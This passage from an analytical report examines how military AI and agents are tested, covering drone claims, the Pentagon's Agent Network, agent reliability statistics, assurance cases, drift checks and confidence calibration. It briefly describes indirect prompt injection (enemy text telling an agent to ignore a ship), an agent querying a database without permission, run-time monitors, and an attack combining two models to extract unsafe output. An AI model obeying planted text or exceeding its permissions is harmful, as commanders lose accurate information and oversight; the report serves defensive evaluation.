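A company can less easily excuse failures as a normal part of testing once it has presented a product as ready for war. Reuters interviewed more than a dozen people and found that some of Anduril's drones had done worse in tests and in combat than the company's claims suggested. Two of its Altius drones crashed during Air Force tests in November 2025. DroneXL (2025) notes that the Pentagon announced a $50 million contract for Altius testing, training and support on the same day. The Altius is a different product from the boats, and we can't calculate a failure rate from two crashes without knowing the number of flights. A buyer who accepts that trials will produce failures should insist on knowing that number and on getting a record of every attempt,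 including the software version used.

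## Testing language models and agents that change after the test

An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and memory. Its behaviour can change without anyone updating it, because what it does on Friday depends partly on what it looked up on Monday and kept. Two agents with the same version number may therefore not behave as similarly as two drone boats running the same software version should.

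On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project to give commanders such agents. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The project builds on software from Palantir, which also makes the Maven Smart System, and from Lumbra, a newer company. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses will be military decision-making and predictive targeting. Later, units are supposed to draw agents from a common network instead of building their own tools.

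The Department of War promises rigorous testing, and says that the agents don't select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. But a commander can only make decisions about what the agents report to her. If ten important things happen overnight and the agents report seven, she makes no decision about the other three. Testers would therefore have to plant known developments in the data and count how many the agents report.

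The project still seems to be at an early stage. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, describes it as agent "development and experimentation", and in October Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) still described it as developing and testing agents. No test results appear to be public. When the project launched, Tucker's *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

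### No answer key, and a different answer each time

Testers can check a recogniser's answers because range staff know which vehicles are launchers, but nobody has a full set of right answers for a campaign plan. Testers can check whether the fuel will last or a bridge will bear the tanks, but experienced planners often disagree about where to attack. A panel of officers can score plans without being told who or what wrote each one, though this is slow and the officers will disagree with one another.

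Using a second language model to judge an agent's test runs is much cheaper, but the judgments are worse. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised model judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. They think model judges are better suited to sorting through test runs than to certifying a system.

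Language models also give different answers to the same question, sometimes even at settings that users expect to prevent it. Two headquarters could give a planning agent the same problem and get different plans, without either staff making a mistake. An average score doesn't show how much this matters. Suppose testers run two planning tools ten times on each of 30 problems, and each tool produces an acceptable plan 80 per cent of the time. The first succeeds every time on 24 problems and fails every time on the other six. The second succeeds eight times in ten on every problem. If a staff can recognise an acceptable plan, they can run the second tool three times and have a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one. Rerunning the first tool on a problem it has failed is useless, so its users need to know which six kinds of problem not to give it. Testers who ran each problem only once probably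 couldn't tell the two tools apart.

An agent also finds some of its own inputs. In one command scenario that Richard and colleagues describe, an agent maintains a picture of the ships around a naval task group and chooses which radars, aircraft and allied networks to query to fill the gaps it identifies. If testers jam one radar to see how well the agent copes, it may turn to other sources. Any change in its accuracy then reflects both the jamming and the new sources, and the testers can't easily separate the two effects.

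An enemy can exploit this by planting text in a document the agent is likely to retrieve, because a language model may treat that text as an instruction. This attack is called *indirect prompt injection*. Checking that an incoming report has the right format won't reveal whether it contains a sentence telling the agent to ignore a certain ship.

### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose an agent completes each step of a task correctly 99 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent. Its chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent.

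| Success rate of each step | 10 steps all succeed | 50 steps all succeed | 200 steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

An agent therefore needs a success rate of 99.9 per cent on each step to complete a 50-step task 95 per cent of the time. By the zero-failure formula in the previous section, testers would need 2,995 faultless trials of single steps to support that rate. Testing whole tasks would take about the same amount of work, since 59 faultless tasks, or 2,950 steps, would support a 95 per cent success rate. Whole tasks are the better choice because the result doesn't depend on the steps being independent.

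If each step independently has a 99 per cent chance of success and a single error fails the task, an agent completes a 50-step task about 61 per cent of the time. Real tasks seldom meet these conditions. An agent may notice and correct its errors, and if it repairs half of them before they do any harm, the success rate rises to about 78 per cent. Steps may also become harder as the agent has more to keep track of, which would lower the rate. An early error can also cause later ones. This doesn't change the 61 per cent, since those runs have already failed, but it makes the failures worse and their causes harder to find.

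An agent's memory can also make one trial affect the next. If the agent stores a wrong conclusion during the third task and reuses it afterwards, the 59 tasks are no longer independent trials. Testers can wipe its memory before each trial, but then they are testing an agent with an empty memory, while a commander in the third week of a campaign will be using one that has accumulated memories.

### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

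Richard and colleagues studied how much of established testing practice still works despite these problems. They extracted 240 distinct practices from 26 documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, on testing and certifying AI-enabled or autonomous systems. They then identified the assumptions behind each one about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, which they sorted into four groups, and argue that agents weaken all eight.

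| Group | What ordinary tests assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | It combines its tools into actions nobody listed |
| | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | It chooses sources during the task |
| | The connected tools and systems stay the same | Someone connects a database or an ally's agent after approval |
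| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from one stable process | Each step depends on earlier ones, and memory links the trials |
| | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes its behaviour under the same version number |
| | The objective stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as the situation develops |
| Composability | Parts behave together much as they did in separate tests | Agents send each other free text that no specification covers |
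| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to intervene | It acts faster, and on more matters, than one officer can follow |

Testing only a sample of each type of action can miss important differences within a type. In one example, an agent that allocates forces proposes two moves. One sends a maintenance unit to a different support area. The other takes away the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both under "reassigning a unit" and try only one of them.

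Human staffs also break many of these assumptions. Officers remember things, change their minds and consult whoever they like, and armies don't require 299 trials without a failure before promoting a major. But a commander has usually had time to learn how her officers think, and one officer's bad habit mostly stays in one headquarters, while a fault in a model can appear on the same day in every headquarters that uses it.

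Richard and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. They interviewed a dozen experts to put their findings in context, but their picture of current practice comes from public descriptions. Classified programmes may therefore already have solved some of these problems, and written frameworks leave out much of what experienced testers do. They inferred the weaknesses by comparing the methods with the properties of agents, and did not test the argument empirically. The argument is convincing as a list of things that can go wrong, but it doesn't establish how far wrong a test result would be for any particular agent. For example, if memory changes only one answer in 10,000, the assumption that the agent is stable is false but harmless.

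### The assurance case and its weak link

An *assurance case* has three parts: claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument that the evidence supports the claims. Richard and colleagues think that the argument is the weak part when the system is an agent. Their naval scenario can illustrate this, with some invented figures:

- *Claim*: throughout a 14-day patrol, the agent identifies at least 95 per cent of ships correctly.
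- *Evidence*: in a series of 24-hour trials, each starting with an empty memory, it identified 970 of 1,000 ships correctly.
- *Argument*: on day 14 the agent will behave as it did in the trials.

The evidence may be accurate and satisfy the test plan, but by day 14 the agent has accumulated two weeks of memory. In the scenario, each officer who comes on watch inherits the picture from the one before, and the agent passes on its own inferences and the sensors' observations without distinguishing them. Its guess on day 2 that a vessel is a fishing boat may appear as fact on day 9. Because nobody has changed the software, the usual procedures don't prompt a retest.

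Distinguishing bad evidence from a bad argument helps the programme office decide what to buy, even though one could call this a case of bad evidence, since the trials took place in the wrong conditions. Another thousand ships in 24-hour trials would strengthen the evidence but leave the argument as weak as before. The office has to narrow the claim, for example to the first 24 hours after a memory wipe, or pay for trials that start with memories copied from long patrols. Wiping the memory every day would be cheap, but the task group wanted the agent largely because it carries the picture from one watch to the next.

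People can write an assurance case without examining its argument. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway after some 30 years of flying. An agent has no such record, but a confident vendor and a tight schedule could make people just as complacent. Someone who gains nothing from approval should have the job of looking for flaws in the argument.

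### Claims that tests can still support

The public record doesn't support a broad claim such as "this agent gives sound advice to commanders". Richard and colleagues think narrower claims could be supported once the methods mature. They set out ten such claims, which largely reduce to four ideas.

The programme office can limit the agent's role, for example to advising on supply routes in one theatre. Makers of self-driving cars similarly declare the roads, speeds and weather a car can handle. Such conditions are harder to specify for a military agent, because the enemy is trying to change them.

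Testers can judge the steps an agent takes as well as its final answer. An agent may recommend the right route after querying a database it had no permission to use, or after misreading two reports in ways that cancel out. A tester can write a rule such as "the agent checks the position of friendly forces before it proposes any strike" and apply it to the log of every run, even though the wording of the plans differs each time.

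Software can enforce some rules while the agent is running, by blocking a forbidden action when the model's output becomes a command to a tool. This is a run-time monitor, with the same strengths and limits as the ones described earlier. It can stop an agent from sending orders without an officer's approval, but it can't stop the agent from misunderstanding what the commander wants.

Finally, testers can measure how much the agent's behaviour varies between identical runs. They need that figure to tell whether a later difference is a real change or ordinary variation.

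Groups of agents need tests of their own. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, in which two models each produced unsafe output for a malicious user less than 3 per cent of the time, but the user got it 43 per cent of the time by combining them. The experiment was a deliberate attack on two models outside any command system, so the figures don't apply to a headquarters, but they do show that models that pass a test separately can fail it together. Agents can also fail together when nobody is attacking them. In a planning scenario from Richard and colleagues, separate agents work on supply, strikes and intelligence collection. Each produces a sound plan, but the plans assume different positions for the same forces, and the contradiction appears only when another agent combines them.

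All ten claims belong to the first three groups of assumptions. The study names supervisability as a problem but doesn't assess how to recover it, because that would take experiments with people and a measured baseline for the agent's own performance. The study therefore offers no way to prove the promise that commanders will stay in charge of every decision. Many of the methods it proposes come from recent preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command.

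### Giving evidence an expiry date

If an agent can change after approval, the approval shouldn't be permanent. Richard and colleagues treat the decision to field an agent as a continuing one, and want any uncertainty that tests can't remove to have defined expiry conditions and an owner. They don't prescribe periods or job titles. For the naval agent, a programme office might write something like this:

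| Evidence | It expires when | Owner | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with memory up to 14 days old | The memory is older than 14 days | Task group's operations officer | Restores a checked memory, or warns users that the picture is untested |
| Results with the current language model | Anyone replaces or retrains the model | Programme manager | Repeats the core tests before release |
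| Results with the current sources and agents | Anyone connects a new one | Programme manager | Tests the whole assembly again |
| All results | Six months pass | Operational test agency | Reviews the claims against recent use |

Naming an owner in the third column achieves little unless that person has the power to suspend the agent. The work in the second row could take up a lot of a programme manager's time, because the Pentagon aims to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their release. Medical regulators have a partial remedy, which the study also mentions. They approve a limited range of changes in advance, and the manufacturer retests fully only when it goes beyond that range.

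Calendar dates and declared changes won't catch an agent that drifts on its own. One way to detect drift is to keep a frozen copy of the agent that passed its tests, and periodically run the copy and the fielded agent on the same sample of live inputs. Suppose two runs of the frozen copy disagree on 8 per cent of inputs. On 200 inputs, testers would expect about 16 disagreements by chance. If the fielded agent disagrees with the copy on 24, something may have changed, because chance alone would produce 24 or more only about 3 per cent of the time. A task group that ran this check weekly with a trigger of 24 would still average between one and two false alarms a year.

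A real alarm doesn't show which agent is right. The fielded agent may disagree because it has learned something true about local shipping. Someone has to look at the cases. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent which changes its priorities because of new intelligence can look just like one that has misread the commander's intent. If the cause is a false report in the agent's memory, deleting the report may not be enough, because the agent may already have copied it into summaries and passed it to other agents.

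Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who commands the US Army's cyber force, said in October 2026 that human teams check its AI agents' work every day, retrain the agents where necessary and gradually decide what they may do alone, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). For now, a person remains in the loop for all of the work. Daily checks are more than most approval schemes include, but each retraining makes an agent's earlier record weaker evidence of how it will perform. Eubank described no fixed standard for granting more freedom, so an agent could be given it after a few weeks of easy tasks.

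### Whether reliability is the right standard for a plan

C. Anthony Pfaff, who heads a research department at the US Army War College, argues in *From Reliability to Fit* (2026) that testers of planning aids are measuring the wrong thing. He accepts reliability as a standard for systems that classify vehicles or describe the present, because people can in principle check the output. But he borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between *puzzles*, which have a right answer that more data helps to find, and *mysteries*, such as what the enemy intends, which have no objectively correct solution. A plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed only by coincidence.

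He also argues that reliability can make people careless, citing work by John Zerilli and colleagues, who hold that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. This dilemma, described in the first section, is easy to overstate. If a system is right 90 per cent of the time and a team catches half its errors, together they are right at most 95 per cent of the time. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time does better even if nobody checks it, unless its rare errors do much more harm.

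Pfaff would replace reliability with fit, which is how well the people, models and procedures as a whole suit their environment. *Representational* fit means the system presents relevant information accurately and intelligibly, without overloading people. *Inferential* fit means people and machine together arrive at plausible explanations that can guide action. *Adaptive* fit means those explanations lead to timely decisions, and the staff and the system revise their picture when events contradict it. Commanders and staffs would assess all three in every decision cycle and watch for drift. He compares this to how soldiers already judge a combat unit, by whether the unit as a whole works where it has to fight.

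This describes what a commander needs better than an accuracy score does. But somebody has to measure fit too, and the commentary contains no measures or data. If a staff just asks itself every morning whether the system still fits, it is judging its own understanding, and a fluent but mistaken plan can make people feel they understand the situation very well.

Parts of this problem can be measured. Staffs can check the fuel and distances in any plan. They can also score an agent's predictions. If it makes 100 forecasts that it rates 70 per cent likely, such as that the enemy will cross a river by Thursday, about 70 should come true. The score may mislead if the commander acts on a forecast and prevents the event, for example by blowing up the bridge. To test fit, testers could plant 20 important reports and count how many reach the staff's picture of the situation. They could also have outside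 officers rate the staff's explanations without knowing which teams used AI, and change a key fact halfway through an exercise to see how long the staff takes to revise the plan. Testers would have to repeat each test under stated conditions, so they would need the same statistics as before, but they would now be testing a team.

Pfaff's argument about judging plans by results is stronger. Suppose one staff's plans win 60 per cent of war games and another's win 50 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, testers would need nearly 400 games for each staff. No headquarters will play that many, so it will have to evaluate its planning aid using indirect measures and officers' judgement of plans whose merits they can't prove. How useful that judgement is also depends on the kind of AI. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop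 Saying "AI"*, argue that criticisms of one type of military system often don't transfer to another, and a planning agent may contain several types. Testers still need to measure the error rate of the agent's recogniser, even if they have to evaluate its plans in another way.

In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, joined the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies in asking industry for a system that could make some of these comparisons. Michael Peck reported in Military Times that they want the system to test any contractor's AI and assess new models continuously as they come out. They also want it to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, measuring workload as well as mission performance, and to simulate failing networks and run automated attacks on the models.

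The most important comparison is between staffs alone, the AI alone, and staffs using the AI. Suppose staffs alone produce an acceptable plan 70 per cent of the time, the AI alone 78 per cent, and staffs using the AI 74 per cent. A trial that compared only staffs with and without the AI would show an improvement, but it would not show that the staffs were discarding good plans from the AI.

Proposals were due on 24 March 2026. The notice describes what the Defense Innovation Unit wanted and does not show that a working system exists. The unit also wanted the system to establish what counts as a good score. A contractor could use error rates to propose a good score for a recogniser, but officers who know the mission would have to agree on what a good campaign plan looks like before the contractor could score one.

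## Showing commanders when to trust an output

A brigade commander can learn from a test report that the recogniser labels 90 of 100 vehicles correctly. When she looks at one vehicle at dusk, she needs to know whether that label is correct, and more trials would only make the average more precise. General trust in the system doesn't help her either. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They reported more trust in AI for strategic decisions if it was more precise and came with some human control and international oversight. These features describe the system as a whole and don't distinguish its correct outputs from its wrong ones.

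To help with one output, the screen has to show something that differs from case to case. There are five main candidates.

| What the screen shows | Example for one vehicle | What the commander still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | "Launcher, 90%" | Whether labels marked 90% are right 90% of the time |
| Envelope warning | "Haze thicker than in any test" | Whether this label is wrong |
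| Underlying evidence | The image, beside a thermal image | What it means, if she lacks the time or skill to read it |
| Explanation | "Long tubes visible on the truck bed" | Whether the tubes are really there |
| Record in similar cases | "Right in 23 of 30 checked cases in haze" | Whether this case is similar enough |

The last row looks the most solid, but 23 right out of 30 is compatible with a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 59 to 88 per cent. If the designer narrows "similar" to haze, forest and this type of truck, the cases will be closer to the commander's, but there may be only four of them.

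### Whether 90 per cent means 90 per cent

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches how often outputs with that score are right. For example, 90 per cent of the labels marked 90 per cent should be right. Testers check this by grouping outputs by score and measuring the share of each group that is right.

| Score shown | Outputs | Right | Actual share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 15 points |
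| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0 points |

To get one figure, they average the gaps, weighted by the number of outputs in each group. If group *k* holds *n*ₖ of the *N* outputs, has the score *s*ₖ and is right in a share *a*ₖ of cases, the average gap is

Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |*a*ₖ − *s*ₖ|.

Here that is (200/300) × 15 + (100/300) × 0, or 10 percentage points. Researchers call this the expected calibration error. It is useful for comparing two versions of a recogniser, but a commander should ask for the table, because it shows that the whole gap is in the high scores, which she is most likely to act on.

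Scores with a small calibration gap can still fail to show which outputs are wrong. The recogniser in the table is right in 210 of 300 cases. If it marked every label 70 per cent, its calibration would be perfect, but nobody could use the scores to find the 90 wrong labels. A requirement therefore also needs a measure of how well the scores separate right outputs from wrong ones.

Calibration can also hold on average but fail in the conditions that matter. A system might give 200 labels a confidence of 90 per cent and get 180 right, so testers who pool the results will report perfect calibration. But 160 of those labels might have been made in clear air, where 152 (95 per cent) were right, and the other 40 in haze, where only 28 (70 per cent) were right.

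Engineers can often correct a recogniser's confidence scores without retraining it. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues showed that many modern image networks were overconfident. Dividing a network's raw scores by a single number, fitted on images held back from training, removed most of the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. The network still makes the same mistakes, and the correction holds only for conditions like those in the held-back images.

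### From a score to a decision

How high a score has to be depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a "launcher" label is right, *A* the cost of acting on a wrong label and *H* the cost of holding back on a right one. Acting has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*)*A* is less than *pH*, which means when

*p* > *A*/(*A* + *H*).

If acting wrongly is nine times as bad as wrongly holding back, the commander should act only when the probability that acting is right is above 90 per cent. This threshold falls to 50 per cent if the two mistakes are equally bad and rises to 99 per cent if acting wrongly is 99 times as bad.

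This example uses the 200 labels that the recogniser marks 90 per cent. It assumes that their unrounded scores are just above 90 per cent, so the rule favours acting. Each wrongful failure to act counts as one unit of harm, and each wrongful action counts as nine.

| | Cost if 180 are right, as the score implies | Cost if 150 are right, as in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Act on all 200 | 20 × 9 = 180 | 50 × 9 = 450 |
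| Hold back on all 200 | 180 × 1 = 180 | 150 × 1 = 150 |

If the scores were accurate, following the rule and holding back would do about equal harm. Because they are not, a commander who follows the rule does three times as much harm as one who holds back, even though she has reasoned correctly from the score on her screen.

She usually has a third choice, to look again. If sending a second drone counts as a loss of 0.3 units and always shows whether the label is right, it has the lowest expected loss whenever *p* lies between 30 per cent and about 97 per cent. Over most of that range she only needs to know that the label is neither almost certain nor very unlikely to be right, so a display with three bands might serve her as well as one with percentages.

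Very high thresholds are difficult to use. To support the claim that labels marked 99 per cent are right 99 per cent of the time, testers would need 299 such labels without an error, by the formula for zero-failure tests given earlier, and another 299 in each new condition. The two kinds of error are also hard to weigh, since officers will disagree about how many escaped launchers are as bad as one dead driver. A high score also does not make a strike lawful. But someone still chooses a threshold. If the screen shows only the word "launcher" whenever the score passes a fixed level, the contractor has decided how to weigh escaped launchers against dead drivers for every commander who uses it.

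### What people do with a score

In 2019 Brigadier General Richard Ross Coffman, who led the US Army's work on future armoured vehicles, suggested that everything a machine reports should carry a "confidence factor", according to Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI*. He also wanted machines to be at least as good as people, and noted that human gunners find only 80 to 85 per cent of the targets they scan for.

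To judge whether a confidence factor helps, researchers have to count both how often people follow correct advice and how often they reject incorrect advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition under which people rely appropriately on AI if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. If a display makes people follow the AI more often, the increase may come from cases where the AI is wrong.

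Civilian evidence on confidence scores is mildly encouraging. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues, reviewed in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), showing a score helped people match their trust to the AI's accuracy but did not improve the decisions they made with it. A likely reason is that people and machines often find the same cases hard. If haze prevents an analyst from identifying a vehicle, knowing that the recogniser is also unsure doesn't help. In breast cancer diagnosis, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that low scores reduced trust and agreement with the AI and slowed decisions, while high scores raised trust slightly. These effects are roughly what a designer would want, provided the low scores fall on the wrong answers and users have time for slower decisions.

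People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score if they get feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 civilians watched one-second animations of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence score. They had to judge whether the answer was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the score could help them. With an overconfident AI, people judged correctly 55 per cent of the time in the first ten of 50 trials and 87 per cent in the last ten. When Li and Steyvers reversed the scores, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44 per cent of people failed to learn the pattern.

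They suggest that designers could worry less about calibration if people can make this correction themselves. That doesn't apply well to a brigade, because the participants found out immediately after every trial whether the AI had been right, and the AI was overconfident in the same way throughout. An officer may never find out what was in the truck, and the recogniser's overconfidence will change with the weather.

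A military system should not exaggerate its confidence, even though exaggeration can improve decisions when people would otherwise reject too much good advice. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes an experiment in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI appeared more confident than it was. But a commander can't use an inflated score in the cost rule, and she may discount every later score once she discovers the inflation.

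Few published military experiments have varied a score shown with each output. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) instead varied what people were told about the source's testing. It asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then showed them a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and let them change their answers. Some read that the source had been extensively tested for the task, others that it was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases with the first description and 4.6 per cent with the second. The description made almost no difference in a comparison group of civilians of similar age.

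Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets respond to evidence of testing, as an army would hope. But they had made the recommendations right or wrong at random, so "extensively tested" sources were no more accurate than the others. It was sensible for the cadets to rely on the description, and they had no way to find out that it was uninformative in this experiment. A programme office that puts "tested" on a screen should expect officers to act on it, and should say what the tests covered.

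In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets in Australia short films of a person who might be about to attack, and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some films had correct AI labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference, even when the researchers darkened and blurred the films. But only 27 cadets saw the blurred version, so the experiment could have missed an important effect. In one comparison, replacing a wrong label with none lowered the estimated chance of a right decision from 87 to 70 per cent, and even that difference was not statistically significant.

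Many of the cadets said they stopped trusting the AI after its first visible mistake, even though its later labels were often right. Every label had looked equally certain, so one error made the cadets doubt them all. A low confidence score on the wrong label might have limited the loss of trust, and the researchers recommend testing displays that show confidence values next.

### Explanations and the evidence behind them

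In the most detailed recent test, explaining an output mainly made people agree with it more, although an explanation should help them catch a wrong output by exposing the bad reasoning behind it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 civilians whether used cars were overpriced. A language model gave them all verdicts that were right 75 per cent of the time. Some also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, some saw written explanations, and some saw both.

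| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice overridden | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Separate verdicts as well | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| An explanation as well | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Both | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Explanations raised the share of right decisions by about three percentage points because people accepted more advice, whether right or wrong, and most of it was right. People in all four groups would have done better by accepting all the advice, which would have scored 75 per cent.

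Accepting more advice helps only if the two mistakes cost about the same. In 1,000 decisions, people who saw one verdict accepted wrong advice 141 times and rejected right advice 242 times. Those who saw everything did so 161 and 170 times. If accepting wrong advice is nine times as bad, the total cost rises from 1,511 units to 1,619, so the display with the best accuracy does more harm than the plainest one. (The increase from 141 to 161 is small enough to be chance, but there is certainly no sign of the fall that a safety officer would want.)

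The separate verdicts influenced people only when the verdicts agreed. Agreement was no guide to whether the AI was right, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that it was right equally often whether its verdicts agreed or conflicted. In a vehicle with a colour camera and a thermal camera, agreement may well be good evidence if the two cameras fail at different times. Testers would have to measure how strong that evidence is. The designer could then adopt one of the study's suggestions, showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and explain what a conflict means, such as "when the cameras disagree, the label is right 60 per cent of the time".

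Other civilian studies had similar results. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations didn't improve it further. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found that when the AI's suggestion was wrong and unexplained, tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and lay people 76 per cent. Highlighting parts of the text made no notable difference. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people who could consult a mostly wrong AI almost stopped admitting ignorance, gave more wrong answers and were more confident in them. Rewarding accuracy only partly restored their caution. An operator's screen should therefore make "unidentified" as easy to choose as "launcher".

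In the largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close copy of a real targeting aid and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). People were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that more detailed information removed the difference. He found no sign of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

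According to the abstract, the explanations also made people's evaluations more thoughtful, which would be a benefit. But people could be equally willing to approve strikes proposed by the AI and by officers without being good at rejecting the wrong ones. If the AI deserved less trust than the officers, removing the difference was a mistake. Survey respondents also know that nobody will die, and they aren't working through a queue of targets in the middle of the night.

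Explanations seem to help most when people can check them. National Intelligence University (2023) reported that experienced professionals were more accurate when they worked with more explainable AI agents. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some people treated faulty logic in an explanation as a warning that the answer was wrong. People who used the underlying evidence tended to rely less on the AI, while those who used its explanations tended to rely on it more. These are correlations, and people who already distrusted the AI may have gone looking for the evidence. Still, they are a reason to prefer explanations that direct the analyst to something she can verify. For example, "Tubes visible here", with a box drawn on the image, lets her check the claim and possibly reject it, whereas "The vehicle's overall profile is consistent with a launcher"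 gives her a reason to agree but nothing specific to check.

### Why scores fail in unfamiliar conditions

The arithmetic inside a typical recogniser explains why it can be very confident about something it has never seen. The network computes a raw number for each label it knows, then converts these into shares that add up to 100 per cent. With two labels, the share for "launcher" depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

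1/(1 + e^−(launcher − truck)).

If a clear picture of a launcher produces 6 for "launcher" and 2 for "truck", the difference is 4 and the score is 98 per cent. An object that resembles neither might produce −4 and −8, which also differ by 4, so it gets the same score. The score depends only on the difference, so it doesn't show that both numbers were low.

In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues at Google tested several ways of producing better confidence scores on increasingly distorted images. Calibration got worse as the distortion grew, and good calibration on ordinary images did not guarantee good calibration on distorted ones. Averaging several separately trained networks held up best, but it required several times as much computing. The US Air Force's target recognition program described earlier had a gap of about 65 points between confidence and accuracy with its second sensor.

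A commander therefore needs the envelope warning most when the score looks most reassuring. If the screen shows "98%" in large type and "outside tested conditions" in small type, many people will read the number and miss the warning. It would be safer to remove the number and show "launcher, reliability unknown", because the score is not a probability in those conditions and putting it into the cost rule would give a meaningless result. Some officers will object that removing the number withholds information.

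### What a language model's confidence is worth

Engineers can also get a confidence score for a language model's answer. They can read the probabilities that the model assigns to its words, ask it how sure it is, or ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives that answer.

A language model's confidence in an answer can be estimated from its internal probabilities, from the confidence it states in words, or from how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. Each method works to some extent. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's internal probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before the company trained it to be a helpful assistant, but much less closely afterwards. The same year, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that for models trained in this way, stated confidence was often a better guide than internal probabilities. But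 Miao Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence mostly fell between 80 and 100 per cent, often in multiples of five, whether or not the answer was right. In 2024 OpenAI asked several models short factual questions, repeating each question 100 times. More frequent answers were more likely to be right, and for the best-calibrated model, frequency roughly equalled accuracy.

Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse, so testers need to measure a model's calibration rather than reuse these figures. An analyst using a staff tool can reasonably use its stated confidence to decide which answers to check first, once testers have shown that low-confidence answers are wrong more often on that task, with that model and that wording of the question. To use stated confidence as a probability in the cost rule, testers need to make a table like the one for the recogniser, and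 a new one whenever the model changes.

Asking a model the same question 100 times may not expose false intelligence. If the enemy has planted a false report and the model retrieves it every time, all 100 answers will agree. Agreement shows only that the model is consistent given its sources, so the analyst still has to judge the sources.

A single confidence score also doesn't show which claims in a long answer are unreliable. An assessment of a ship's cargo may contain 19 sound claims and one unsound claim that the cargo is nuclear. Each claim should have its own confidence score and source beside it, and these should remain when somebody copies the text into another document. In the case of the Chinese ship, the standard report format hid the chatbot's part in the finding. Even a perfectly calibrated score would have been useless if the format had dropped it.

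### Choosing what goes on the screen

At the pace derived earlier from the Maven targeting goal, each member of a 20-person cell handles 50 decisions an hour. Reading a 15-second explanation for each one would take twelve and a half minutes of that hour. People will skip either the explanations or the images. A sensible default display shows the label, a band for the score and any warning, with the evidence one click away.

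Showing the evidence isn't enough if people have to do arithmetic to understand it. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of a crew rejecting a correct output, saying the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft as civilian. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending. Operators had to compare successive altitude readings to see the trend, and reviewers later proposed that the main display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

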